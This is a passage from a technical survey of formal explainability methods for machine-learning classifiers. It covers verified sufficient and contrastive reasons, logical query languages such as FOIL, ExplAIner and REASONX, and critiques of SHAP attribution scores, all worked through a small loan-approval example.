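Intervals can be wider than the true range of scores, so an overlap doesn't settle whether the decision can change. The verifier must then compute tighter bounds or split the region into cases, which can take exponential time. If it still can't decide, the deletion procedure has to keep the feature, so the explanation remains sufficient but may be longer than necessary.

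The method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* saves time by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs intervals that are certain to contain the original network's scores, so any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a check fails, the method tests the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample fails there, the method splits some merged neurons and tries again. The smaller network starts with 10% of the original number of neurons and grows in steps of ten percentage points, up to 100%.

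The experiments used three image classifiers. The weight counts in this table are calculated from the published layer sizes, and each arrow points from the standard method's result to the new method's result.

| Images | Weights | Allowed change per pixel | Mean time per image | Mean pixels in explanation at time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (784 pixels) | 0.4 million | 0.01 | 208 s → 122 s | 409 → 204 |
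| Small photographs (1,024 pixels) | 4.2 million | 0.001 | 1,838 s → 1,181 s | 449 → 308 |
| Traffic signs (1,024 pixels) | 0.6 million | 0.01 | 23,504 s → 10,235 s | 502 → 231 |

The exact method took nearly three hours for one traffic sign. Anchors, the sampling method discussed earlier, took about a second or less per image, but its explanations were sufficient in only 25%, 3% and 17% of cases. The exact method took almost nine times as long on the traffic-sign network as on the photograph network, even though the traffic-sign network has a seventh of the weights, so the number of weights is a poor guide to computing time. The larger allowed change to the traffic-sign images may be one reason, since it leaves more inputs to rule out.

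The allowed change, listed in its own column, affects what "sufficient" means. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.01 is barely visible. The guarantee is that the label stays the same under any change of this size to the pixels outside the explanation, and it does not cover larger changes such as painting over them. If the label stays the same under every change of this size to the whole picture, the empty set is a sufficient explanation. For the refused loan applicant, a limit of 0.01 would rule out every change to a yes-or-no feature, so the empty set would count as a sufficient explanation of her refusal. Short explanations of this kind may therefore reflect a robust network or a small allowed change as much as a decision that depends on few pixels.

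Two more recent methods handle larger networks by giving up some minimality. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a relaxed definition for cases where the verifier can't determine whether a feature matters. Its method produced explanations for image networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, about the largest scale so far. However, those networks had been trained to make robustness easy to prove, so they are a favourable case. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) discards many irrelevant features at once instead of testing them in sequence. Its explanations may not be minimal, but it also bounds how far each one is from a minimal explanation. On medium to large networks, it produced shorter explanations than VeriX+, an earlier verifier-based method, and took less time.

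None of these results covers models close in size to the largest in use. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) say in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

### Networks built to be explained

Their own approach is to change the network. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

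score(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The method can then rank the features much as in a linear model. A verifier bounds how far each small network can move the score towards the other decision, and the method sorts the features by that amount. A binary search through the sorted list then finds a smallest sufficient reason. With thirty features, the binary search needs about five checks of the whole model, while a standard search for the smallest reason might need a billion.

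On a breast cancer dataset, the new method's explanations contained 4.0 features on average and took 36 seconds. The usual deletion procedure, which guarantees only a minimal reason, gave explanations with 16.3 features at best and took more than ten minutes. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, the new method took longer than the better version of deletion (318 seconds against 250), but its explanations contained 5.6 features instead of 9.5.

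People usually interpret additive models by plotting each small network's output. Even with only one input per plot, sampling can miss a narrow dip between two points, which is enough to make an explanation wrong. To test this approach, the researchers replaced every verifier check with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The resulting explanations were shorter and took only five to seven seconds, but the verifier could confirm just 31% of them on one credit dataset and 25% on HELOC.

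An additive model can represent the loan model, using the weights 1, 1 and 2, but not a rule that approves people with exactly one of two features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) allows small networks that take several features at once. It proves that even with a fixed limit on the number of features per small network, finding a smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for networks in general.

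The problem becomes manageable again if the interacting features fall into small separate groups, because the method can treat each group as a unit and still find a smallest reason. On HELOC, this method produced explanations with 21% of the features in about 12 minutes, while deletion took about 50 minutes and kept at least 55%. Larger groups made the search harder. On a bike-rental dataset, using sets of four interacting features instead of pairs raised test accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930, but the method no longer finished in every case.

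### Are interpretable models cheap to question?

Barceló and colleagues proposed judging the interpretability of a type of model by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about it. They call one type more "c-interpretable" than another for a given question if answering that question falls in a lower complexity class for the first type. This measure agrees with common opinion in the broadest comparison, since nearly every question in the table is easier to answer for trees and linear models than for neural networks.

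Neither trees nor linear models make exact answers easier to compute overall, and one question is NP-complete even for a single tree, the standard example of a readable model. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature and are considered interpretable. If each feature has a small fixed set of possible values, finding the smallest sufficient or contrastive reason takes polynomial time. With continuous features, it still takes polynomial time if the curves are splines (smoothly joined polynomials), but it is hard if they are neural networks or boosted trees. The neural additive method gives the hard checks to a verifier, one small network at a time.

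A regulator might ask whether a protected characteristic such as sex ever affects a model's decision. For additive models whose features each have a few fixed values, this question is coNP-complete, whatever the shape of the curves. As with linear models, this is because a small contribution matters only if the others can add up to just below the threshold. Someone can therefore read every curve and still be unable to say whether a feature with a small effect ever changes a decision.

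A model can be unreadable even when a computer can answer questions about it quickly. A decision tree with a million leaves is too big for anyone to read, but a computer can find the smallest change to an input that reverses the tree's decision by going through the leaves once. Barceló and colleagues measure how much computation it takes to answer a given question, and they do not claim that this captures what people mean by interpretability. Their measure matters to an applicant who wants a correct answer and has no interest in reading the model.

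## Logics for stating explanation questions

So far, each kind of question has come with its own definition and usually its own algorithm. Databases avoid this with query languages such as SQL, in which users describe the records they want and the system works out how to find them. Several groups have designed similar languages for classifiers. The user writes a question as a formula, and one general procedure answers it for every model of a suitable type. Writing notions of explanation as formulas also lets people combine two notions in one query, or prove that a language cannot express a particular notion.

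### Application forms with blanks

Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, proposed a deliberately small language called FOIL, for "first-order interpretability logic". First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). In FOIL, variables stand for partial instances, which are inputs that may have values missing, like an application form with blanks. If ⊥ marks a blank, (⊥,0,0) is a form that leaves the job question open and reports no guarantor and no good record. The loan model has 27 such forms, eight of them complete.

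FOIL has two basic statements:

- x ⊆ y, "x is contained in y", means that y agrees with x wherever x has an entry. So (⊥,0,0) is contained in (1,0,0) but not in (1,1,0).
- Pos(x) means that x is complete and the model approves it.

Users build everything else from these two. A form is complete if no other form contains it:

Full(x) = ∀y (x ⊆ y → x = y)

The formula for a sufficient reason in the weak sense, which need not be minimal, is

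SR(x, y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z [(y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z))]

The formula is true exactly when x is a complete application, y is part of it, and every complete application that contains y gets the same decision as x. Let x be the refused applicant, (1,0,0), and y the form (⊥,0,0). The complete applications that contain y are (0,0,0) and (1,0,0). The loan model f refuses both, so the formula is true. If y is instead (⊥,⊥,0), the formula is false because z can be (1,1,0), which f approves.

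A minimal sufficient reason needs one more condition:

MSR(x, y) = SR(x, y) ∧ ∀z [(z ⊆ y ∧ SR(x, z)) → z = y]

In words, y is a sufficient reason for x and contains no other sufficient reason. For the refused applicant, (⊥,0,0) meets both conditions, while her whole form is a sufficient reason but fails the second condition because it contains (⊥,0,0).

Users can also ask about applications that nobody has made. With one query in the 2021 paper, a user can check whether some approved application contains a given form y and would stay approved after any single change. In the loan model, only (1,1,1) would stay approved after any single change, so the answer is yes for a blank form and no for a form that reports a missing guarantor. Arenas and colleagues proved that this query is NP-hard even for decision trees.

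Simpler queries, those that use only "there is" or only "for every", can be answered for a decision tree in polynomial time. In a test on a computer with 2 GB of memory, 60 random queries of this sort were run on 24 trees with up to 350 features and 1,000 leaves. A query took 0.2 seconds on average and never more than 2.5.

### What FOIL cannot express

FOIL can define minimal sufficient reasons, but Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove in *EXPLAINER* that no FOIL formula picks out the smallest sufficient reasons in every decision tree. For three features, someone could write a formula by hand that spells out "exactly one entry" and "exactly two entries", but no single formula works for trees of every size.

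The proof uses two lenders. Each has two lists of requirements, A and B, and approves anyone who meets every requirement on at least one list. An applicant who meets every requirement on both lists has exactly two minimal sufficient reasons, A and B. At the first lender, the lists are equally long, so B is a smallest reason. At the second, B has one more requirement than A, so it isn't. A formula for "smallest" would have to be true of B at the first lender and false at the second.

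Logicians use an Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game to test whether such a formula, with quantifiers nested k deep, could distinguish the lenders. The game lasts k rounds. In each round, one player, the "spoiler", picks a form from either lender, and the other player, the "duplicator", responds with a form from the other lender. The duplicator wins if the forms picked at one lender contain one another, and are approved, in exactly the same pattern as those picked at the other. If the duplicator can always win, no formula with quantifiers nested k deep distinguishes the lenders.

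For any number of rounds k, the duplicator can always win if the lists are long enough. Each form splits a list of requirements into three groups, those marked 1, those marked 0 and those left blank. The duplicator copies small groups exactly and matches a large group with any other large group. The spoiler can keep splitting the groups, but k rounds are too few to reveal one extra item in a very long list. Since this works for every k, no FOIL formula defines "smallest".

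FOIL's other limit is that some of its queries are hard to answer. Suppose the refused applicant asks, "Can I choose whether to have a guarantor so that, whatever happens to my credit record, I can then get the loan by choosing whether to have a job?" The answer for f is yes, because with a guarantor she can make up for a bad record by having a job. Her question alternates between "there is" and "for every", and further alternations can make such questions harder to answer. The 2026 paper proves that for each level of the polynomial hierarchy, some fixed FOIL query is hard for that level, even on decision trees, though no single query is hard for every level. A system that accepted all of FOIL could not rely on SAT solvers, because some queries would probably need more than a polynomial number of calls.

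### ExplAIner

The same paper introduces a language called ExplAIner, which adds one comparison to FOIL and restricts how quantifiers can combine. The comparison x ⪯ y means that y has at least as many entries as x, and x ≺ y means that it has more. A smallest sufficient reason is then easy to define:

SR(x, y) ∧ ¬∃z [z ≺ y ∧ SR(x, z)]

For the approved applicant (1,1,1), this is true of (⊥,⊥,1). It is false of (1,1,⊥), because (⊥,⊥,1) is also sufficient and has fewer entries.

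ExplAIner has three layers:

1. The atomic layer contains formulas that use only ⊆ and ⪯, with any quantifiers. They are about forms and never mention the model. Evaluating a fixed formula takes polynomial time because its truth depends only on a few counts, such as how many features are 1 on one form and blank on the other.
2. The quantified layer adds AllPos(x) and AllNeg(x), which mean that the model approves, or refuses, every complete application that contains x. A formula here may use "there is a form" and "for every single feature value", but not "for every form". If the answer is yes, the form in question proves it, so these queries are in NP.
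3. The top layer combines formulas from the quantified layer with "and", "or" and "not". "There is no smaller sufficient reason" belongs here.

These rules exclude the unrestricted quantifier alternation that makes FOIL hard to evaluate. Some useful questions seem to need such alternation. For example, a feature is relevant if some minimal sufficient reason includes it, and minimality involves a "for every". The ExplAIner formula avoids this by looking for any sufficient reason, minimal or not, that stops being sufficient when the feature is blanked out. Every minimal reason contained in that one must include the feature, because a minimal reason without it would be unchanged by the blanking and would keep the larger reason sufficient.

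ExplAIner can also express the contrastive questions discussed earlier. It writes a contrastive reason as the part of the form that stays fixed, so the reason {x2} for the refused applicant appears as (1,⊥,0). These are the answers to four ExplAIner queries on the loan model:

| Question | (1,0,0), refused | (1,1,1), approved |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | (⊥,0,0) | (⊥,⊥,1) |
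| What is the most that can stay fixed if the decision is to change? | (1,⊥,0) or (1,0,⊥) | (1,⊥,⊥) or (⊥,1,⊥) |
| Which input reverses the decision with the fewest changes? | (1,1,0) or (1,0,1) | (1,0,0) or (0,1,0) |
| Which input keeps the decision despite the most changes? | (0,1,0) | (0,0,1) |

Only the last row shows that f would still refuse the refused applicant if she gave up her job and found a guarantor, and that the approved applicant would keep the loan even if she lost both her job and her guarantor.

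A fixed ExplAIner query needs only a fixed number of SAT calls, however large the model is, though more complicated queries may need more. This guarantee assumes that checking AllPos and AllNeg takes polynomial time, which is true for decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit. It doesn't cover tree ensembles and neural networks, the models people most often want explained, because the check is hard for them.

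### Computing the best answer

ExplAIner is designed for checking a proposed answer, and finding one can be harder. The 2026 paper exhibits a query for which, under standard assumptions, no polynomial number of SAT calls is enough to find an answer, even on decision trees. It therefore defines a narrower language, Opt-FOIL, for computing answers. (*A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) presents an earlier version.) An Opt-FOIL query has the form

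min[ φ(x), order ]

where φ is a condition from the quantified layer and the order, written in the atomic layer, determines which answers are better. Ordering sufficient reasons by containment gives a minimal one, while ordering them by number of entries gives a smallest one.

The procedure first uses the solver to construct a form that satisfies φ, deciding one feature at a time. It then searches for a better form, and repeats this until there is none. For the smallest sufficient reason of (1,1,1), it moves from (1,1,1) to (1,1,⊥) to (⊥,⊥,1) and stops. The number of improvements is at most polynomial in the number of features, because no order written in the atomic layer allows longer chains. The total number of SAT calls is therefore polynomial too.

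Opt-FOIL queries can also combine conditions, as in the paper's example of finding a sufficient reason that two people share. For the refused applicants (1,0,0) and (0,0,0), the minimal shared reason is "no guarantor and no record".

Another example is a query for a second reason that does not contain the first. This partly addresses the worry that a lender could keep an awkward feature out of the explanation by choosing the order of deletion. An applicant who receives {x3} as the reason for her approval can ask for another and get {x1, x2}, but she needs access to the query system, not just the lender's letter.

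### While these features stay fixed

*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*, by Xinghan Liu and Emiliano Lorini, starts from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Its central operator is

[X] φ

which means that φ holds for every possible input that agrees with the actual one on the features in X. In other words, φ is true whatever else varies while the features in X stay fixed. The companion operator ⟨X⟩ φ means that φ holds for at least one such input.

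For the refused applicant, [{x2, x3}] refuse is true, so {x2, x3} is a sufficient reason. It is also minimal, because freeing either feature makes approval possible: ⟨{x3}⟩ approve and ⟨{x2}⟩ approve are both true. If N is the set of all features, the formula for a minimal contrastive reason Y for a refusal is

⟨N∖Y⟩ approve, and for each feature p in Y, [(N∖Y) ∪ {p}] refuse

In words, changing only features in Y can lead to approval, but not if any one of them keeps its value. Y = {x2} meets both conditions because f approves (1,1,0), and fixing x2 as well leaves only the applicant's own input, which f does not approve.

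The same operators can express the closest-world conditionals described earlier. Liu and Lorini prove that a minimal contrastive reason always yields a true conditional of this kind, but a true conditional whose if-clause changes several features may not give a minimal contrastive reason. For example, "If she had had a guarantor and a good record, the lender would have approved her" is true of the refused applicant, but {x2, x3} is not a minimal contrastive reason because either change alone would have been enough.

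They also use the operator to define bias. A decision is biased if ⟨U⟩ applied to the opposite decision is true, where U is the set of unprotected features. In their example, a lender accepts people who have a job and are either male or property owners. Alice has a job but rents her flat, so the lender refuses her. If her job and property status stayed the same but her gender changed, the lender would accept her, so the refusal is biased. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when it has a minimal contrastive reason made up only of protected features.

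FOIL can express the same test, but less directly. It has no names for features, so the user has to supply two sample forms that mark the unprotected features. In either language, the test misses many other kinds of unfairness, as Arenas and colleagues acknowledge. If few women in Alice's town own property, a lender could stop using gender, require applicants to own property, and still pass the test.

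Some definitions of a sufficient reason require excluding impossible inputs. The modal logic can also do this, but FOIL has no built-in way to do so.

### A black box as a set of candidates

The logics above apply to a known classifier. In *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, Liu and Lorini (2022) drop this requirement by representing a black box as the set of classifiers compatible with what a person knows. They evaluate each formula for an input paired with a candidate classifier from that set. The operator □I ranges over all inputs with the classifier fixed, and □F ranges over all candidates with the input fixed, so □F φ means that the person knows φ.

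Suppose the refused applicant has seen the lender's decisions on the six combinations in its data. The decisions on (0,1,0) and (1,1,0) are missing, which leaves four possible classifiers. Suppose she also knows that a favourable feature never counts against anyone. This excludes the classifier that approves (0,1,0) but refuses (1,1,0), and leaves three:

| Candidate | Decision on (1,1,0) | Minimal reason for refusing (1,0,0) |
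|---|---|---|
| (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ x3, the loan model f | approve | {x2, x3} |
| x3, the rival model g | refuse | {x3} |
| x2 ∨ x3 | approve | {x2, x3} |

She knows that {x2, x3} is a sufficient reason, since it is sufficient under all three candidates. But she doesn't know of any minimal sufficient reason, because {x2, x3} isn't minimal under g and {x3} isn't sufficient under the other two. With a single known classifier and finitely many features, every decision has a minimal sufficient reason. Liu and Lorini use an example about a conference's rules for accepting papers to show that a person who doesn't know the classifier may not know of any reason that is minimal.

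Another operator represents learning by removing every candidate that is inconsistent with new information. If the applicant learns that the lender approved somebody with input (1,1,0), g is removed. {x2, x3} is minimal for both remaining candidates, so she now knows the exact reason for her refusal without knowing which classifier the lender uses.

Unlike the complexity results for ExplAIner, the published results for these logics concern satisfiability, which is whether a formula is true in at least one possible classifier model, not whether it is true of a particular trained model. For the single-classifier logic, checking satisfiability takes polynomial time if the set of features is finite and fixed. If the number of features is unlimited, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which is much harder than NP as far as anyone knows. For the product logic, the problem is polynomial in the first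 case and no harder than NEXPTIME in the second. These results don't show how long a lender would need to answer one applicant. Listing every candidate classifier is feasible only for toy cases, since even three yes-or-no features allow 256.

### Queries with numbers

FOIL, ExplAIner and the logics of Liu and Lorini all assume yes-or-no features. *REASONX*, which State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) built for decision trees, is a working tool that handles numerical features. It represents both the paths through a tree and the user's conditions as lists of linear constraints, which are equations and inequalities between weighted sums of features. A small set of operators can combine constraints, discard impossible combinations, keep only selected features or minimise a distance. Each answer is also a set of constraints, so the user can build the next question on it.

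To adapt one of their examples, suppose a lender's decision tree refuses anyone whose income and savings total less than €50,000. An applicant with €20,000 of each asks for an imaginary applicant with the same income whom the tree would approve. The answer is any applicant with that income and savings of at least €30,000. If he also asks for the smallest change, the answer is savings of exactly €30,000.

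The user may also leave values open. In another of their examples, a tree uses the room temperature and the warmth a heater adds to predict whether water in a cup is liquid. If the room is at −10 °C and the user doesn't specify the heater, the tool can report that the prediction is "liquid" when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. A query can also involve two trees, such as a lender's model before and after retraining. In a comparison with 16 other methods, State and colleagues list theirs as the only one that supports either feature.

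REASONX's basic explanation is weaker than a minimal sufficient reason because it reports every test on the input's path, even those that the decision didn't depend on. Suppose the loan model is a tree that tests the record, then the job, then the guarantor. The rule for the refused applicant is "no good record, a job and no guarantor, so refuse". The rule is true, but she might conclude from it that her job counted against her. An Opt-FOIL query for a minimal reason would leave the job out.

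For other types of model, REASONX analyzes a surrogate, a decision tree trained to imitate the model. Its answers apply to the model only where the two agree. Training a surrogate for f on the lender's records could produce g, which matches f on every record. REASONX would correctly derive from g that a guarantor makes no difference, but the applicant would get a false answer about f.

### Choosing a language

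| Language | Inputs | What the user must have | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | yes-or-no | a full description of the model | for each level of the polynomial hierarchy, some query is hard, even on trees |
| ExplAIner and Opt-FOIL | yes-or-no | a full description, in a form that makes AllPos and AllNeg quick to check | a fixed number of SAT calls to check an answer; a polynomial number to find a best one with Opt-FOIL |
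| Modal logic | yes-or-no, with impossible inputs excluded if necessary | the classifier's decision on every possible input | known for satisfiability only |
| Product logic | the same | a set of candidate classifiers | known for satisfiability only |
| REASONX | numbers and categories | a decision tree, or a faithful surrogate | can multiply with each applicant added, since the tool combines tree paths |

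For a decision tree with yes-or-no features, Opt-FOIL seems the best choice because it offers exact definitions and a bound on the computation. REASONX is more practical for ordinary financial data, if the lender's model is a tree. The product logic suits an applicant who sees only decisions, but so far it is more a way to state precisely what she can know than a tool she could use.

The restriction to yes-or-no inputs is less severe for trees than it looks. A tree that tests only whether age is at most 16 and at most 24 can't distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, so a few yes-or-no features can replace the exact age. If the user asks about people aged 18 or under, the conversion must also add a feature for whether age is at most 18. The 2021 prototype does the conversion automatically, and it answered each of 20 handwritten queries about students' grades in less than a second, on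 trees with up to 400 leaves.

None of these languages encodes what the features mean, so a solver treats x2 the same way whether it stands for a guarantor or a place of birth. Users have to specify which features are protected, which ones an applicant can change and which combinations are impossible. Some languages make this easier than others. In REASONX, users add a constraint such as "income stays the same". In Opt-FOIL, they can write an order that ignores a chosen feature when comparing answers.

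The languages also don't determine which question to ask. In van Fraassen's terms, a query is a relevance relation written out in full, but writing it out doesn't make it useful. Most loan applicants will never write a logical formula, so someone else has to translate "why me?" into one, and a mistake in the translation produces a correct answer to the wrong question. The notation in the 2021 prototype and REASONX makes queries easier to write, but the user still has to decide what to ask.

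FOIL also cannot count. It can express that some completion of a form is approved, or that all of them are, but not that 70% are. Arenas and colleagues point out that it would need a counting operator and a way to go through all sets of features before it could express the most widely used numerical scores for a feature's contribution.

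## How much each feature contributed

Sufficient and contrastive reasons list features but don't show how much each one mattered. The refused applicant, (1,0,0), knows that the missing guarantor and the missing good record are both part of the reason she was refused, but she may want to know which mattered more. The most popular explanation tools compute attribution scores, which give each feature a number meant to measure its contribution to one output. The score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if the feature lowered it.

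Scoring is harder when features work together. Under f = (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ x3, a job and a guarantor help an applicant only if the applicant has both, so a scoring method has to divide the credit between them.

### The Shapley value

Game theorists had the same problem with players who earn money jointly, and Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. It starts from a value function v, which gives each group S of players the amount v(S) that the group can earn alone. The players then join one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which v changes on arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of these payments over all orders:

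φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), summed over all sets S that leave out i

Here n is the number of players, and the expression in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

To explain a model, we treat its features as the players. SHAP, a tool Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, made this approach popular. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others vary at random. Suppose the loan model's three features are set by independent fair coin flips. The average starts at 5/8, because f approves five of the eight inputs, and falls to 0, the refused applicant's output, once all three features are fixed.

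| Order of fixing | Average output | Job | Guarantor | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| job, guarantor, record | 5/8 → 3/4 → 1/2 → 0 | +1/8 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| job, record, guarantor | 5/8 → 3/4 → 1/2 → 0 | +1/8 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| guarantor, job, record | 5/8 → 1/2 → 1/2 → 0 | 0 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| guarantor, record, job | 5/8 → 1/2 → 0 → 0 | 0 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| record, job, guarantor | 5/8 → 1/4 → 1/2 → 0 | +1/4 | −1/2 | −3/8 |
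| record, guarantor, job | 5/8 → 1/4 → 0 → 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −3/8 |
| **Average (the score)** | | **+1/12** | **−7/24** | **−5/12** |

By these scores, the missing record counted most against her, the missing guarantor somewhat less, and her job slightly in her favour.

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other method has all four of these properties, as *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) recounts:

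- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total change in v. For the applicant, 1/12 − 7/24 − 5/12 = 0 − 5/8.
- Symmetry: two features that always change v by the same amount get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that never changes v scores 0.
- Linearity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

This argument singles out one set of scores only after someone has chosen v, and the properties it assumes are open to dispute. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) reports two objections: efficiency requires the scores to add up even if the features interact, and the resulting scores don't correspond to anything tangible, such as a share of explained variance.

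### Choosing what to average over

If features depend on one another, "the others vary at random" can mean two things. An observational value function averages over the cases in the data that share the fixed values. An interventional value function draws the remaining features from the data regardless of the fixed values, so it can produce combinations that never occur.

In the lender's data, nobody has a guarantor without a good record. If the six combinations that do occur are equally common, the choice makes a visible difference to the refused applicant's scores, both under f and under the rival model g = x3:

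| What v averages over | Model | Job | Guarantor | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | f | +0.083 | −0.292 | −0.417 |
| Fair coins | g | 0 | 0 | −0.500 |
| Lender's data, interventional | f | +0.028 | −0.139 | −0.556 |
| Lender's data, interventional | g | 0 | 0 | −0.667 |
| Lender's data, observational | f or g | 0 | −0.083 | −0.583 |

The observational scores are the same for f and g because the two models agree on every case in the data. The missing guarantor gets a negative score even under g, which does not use guarantors. People without a guarantor are more likely to have a bad record, so the average output for them is lower. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that an unused feature is guaranteed to score 0 with the interventional version, but with the observational version only if the features are independent.

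The most common SHAP software uses the interventional version, which suits an applicant who wants to know about the model. This version can distinguish f from g because it runs the model on (1,1,0), even though no one in the files has those values.

Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, compares the input with a chosen baseline instead. It moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

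scoreⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

The loan model has no slopes, so the scores are computed from x1x2 + x3 − x1x2x3, a smooth function that agrees with the model on all eight inputs. Measured from an ideal applicant, (1,1,1), the refused applicant's scores are 0 for the job and −1/2 each for the guarantor and the record. Measured from an applicant with none of the three, (0,0,0), all her scores are 0, because the lender refuses both people and there is no difference in outcome to divide among the features. A lender who used the second baseline could truthfully report that none of the refused applicant's features contributed anything.

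### A score for an irrelevant feature

The job scores +1/12 with fair coins, yet it is irrelevant to the applicant's refusal in the sense used earlier, because it belongs to none of her minimal sufficient reasons. Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) argue in *Explainability is Not a Game* that such scores mislead people about what mattered, and that they can be far more misleading than in the loan model.

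In the main example, a college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts seven for arts students from urban homes, four for arts students from non-urban homes, and none for the rest. For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, the prediction is therefore one. Being an honours student is sufficient for this prediction, and only a change in honours status could alter it. Yet the SHAP score for honours status is exactly 0.

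| Feature of the student | Score if the model predicts 4 and 7 for other arts students | Score if it predicts 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 0 | +0.28 |
| Urban home | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Studies science | −0.50 | −0.22 |

In the second column, only the predictions for arts students outside the honours programme change, to two and three. Honours status moves from last place to first, although the predictions for all honours students stay the same.

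Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In more than 55% of them, an irrelevant feature can get a larger score, ignoring the sign, than a relevant one. This never happens in the loan model with fair coins. The complete reversal in the student example doesn't occur in any of these functions because it needs features with more possible values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that irrelevant features can outscore relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of features. Later work found similar reversals in continuous models, so they aren't limited to decision tables.

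Marques-Silva and Huang give two reasons for the problem. The Shapley value takes every set of fixed features into account, and the average output depends on the numbers that stand for the classes. A prediction of seven activities counts for more in the average than a prediction of four, even though the student is only asking why the model predicted one activity.

A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores are correct answers to a different question, which is how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output, averaged over all orders in which the features can be learned. If we know nothing else about the student, learning that she is in the honours programme lowers the expected number of activities from 1.42 to 1. If we already know that she studies science, it raises the expected number from 0.5 to 1. Over all orders, the increases and decreases cancel exactly. The applicant's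 +1/12 also correctly reflects that having a job helps across all applicants, since f approves three quarters of those with a job and half of those without.

This reply seems right about the numbers, but it doesn't justify the usual way of reading them. Marques-Silva and Huang cite earlier work on these scores in which 0 is supposed to indicate no contribution. A student who reads her 0 that way will wrongly conclude that leaving the honours programme would make no difference. The loan applicant could likewise read +1/12 to mean that losing her job would have hurt her application, when the lender would have refused her anyway.

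### Borrowing from voting power

The critics later decided that the Shapley value itself was sound and that only the value function was at fault. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, replace the average output with

v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient reason, and 0 otherwise

The idea comes from a 1954 measure of voting power by Shapley and Martin Shubik, which is based on how a voter turns losing coalitions into winning ones. Here, features are fixed one at a time, and a feature's new score is the share of possible orders in which fixing it makes the fixed set sufficient. For the refused applicant, only {x2, x3} and the full set are sufficient. The guarantor completes a sufficient set in three of the six orders, the record in the other three, and the job in none.

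| Applicant | SHAP scores with fair coins (job, guarantor, record) | Repaired scores |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0), refused | +1/12, −7/24, −5/12 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| (0,0,0), refused | −1/12, −1/12, −11/24 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| (1,1,1), approved | +1/12, +1/12, +5/24 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports that, after the repair, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, and that the scores no longer depend on the numbers assigned to the classes. The method therefore works for classes such as "beetle" and "spider" that have no numerical value.

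However, the repaired scores are never negative, so the applicant can't tell from them that her job counts in her favour. SHAP also ranks the record above the guarantor because a good record helps more kinds of applicant, while the repaired scores rank them equally because her refusal depends on both in the same way. The repaired scores seem more useful if she wants to know why the lender refused her.

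The new value function also requires checking whether S is sufficient, which is hard for neural networks. The prototype, nuSHAP, therefore checks only whether S is sufficient within a sample of inputs, such as the training data. It then estimates the scores from random orderings of the features, with a known bound on the error. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting explanations are accurate for the sample but may not be accurate for the model.

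Within the lender's data, as noted earlier, {x2} is sufficient for approving (1,1,1) even under g, so the guarantor gets a score of 1/2. The proof that irrelevant features score 0 does not rule this out, because the guarantor is irrelevant in the model but relevant in the sample. Running the model on extra inputs, including ones like (1,1,0), would correct the score in this example.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using 50 cases from each tabular dataset and 20 images of handwritten digits. They scored agreement on the top five features from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a flower dataset with four features to 0.00 on the digits, which have 784 pixels. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools, which overstates the result for the smallest datasets. Disagreement also can't show which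 tool is wrong, because the two estimate different quantities.

The dispute continues. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. Marques-Silva (2026) called rigorous explanation with LIME, SHAP or Anchors "a myth" in an invited conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

### Can a score predict the effect of a change?

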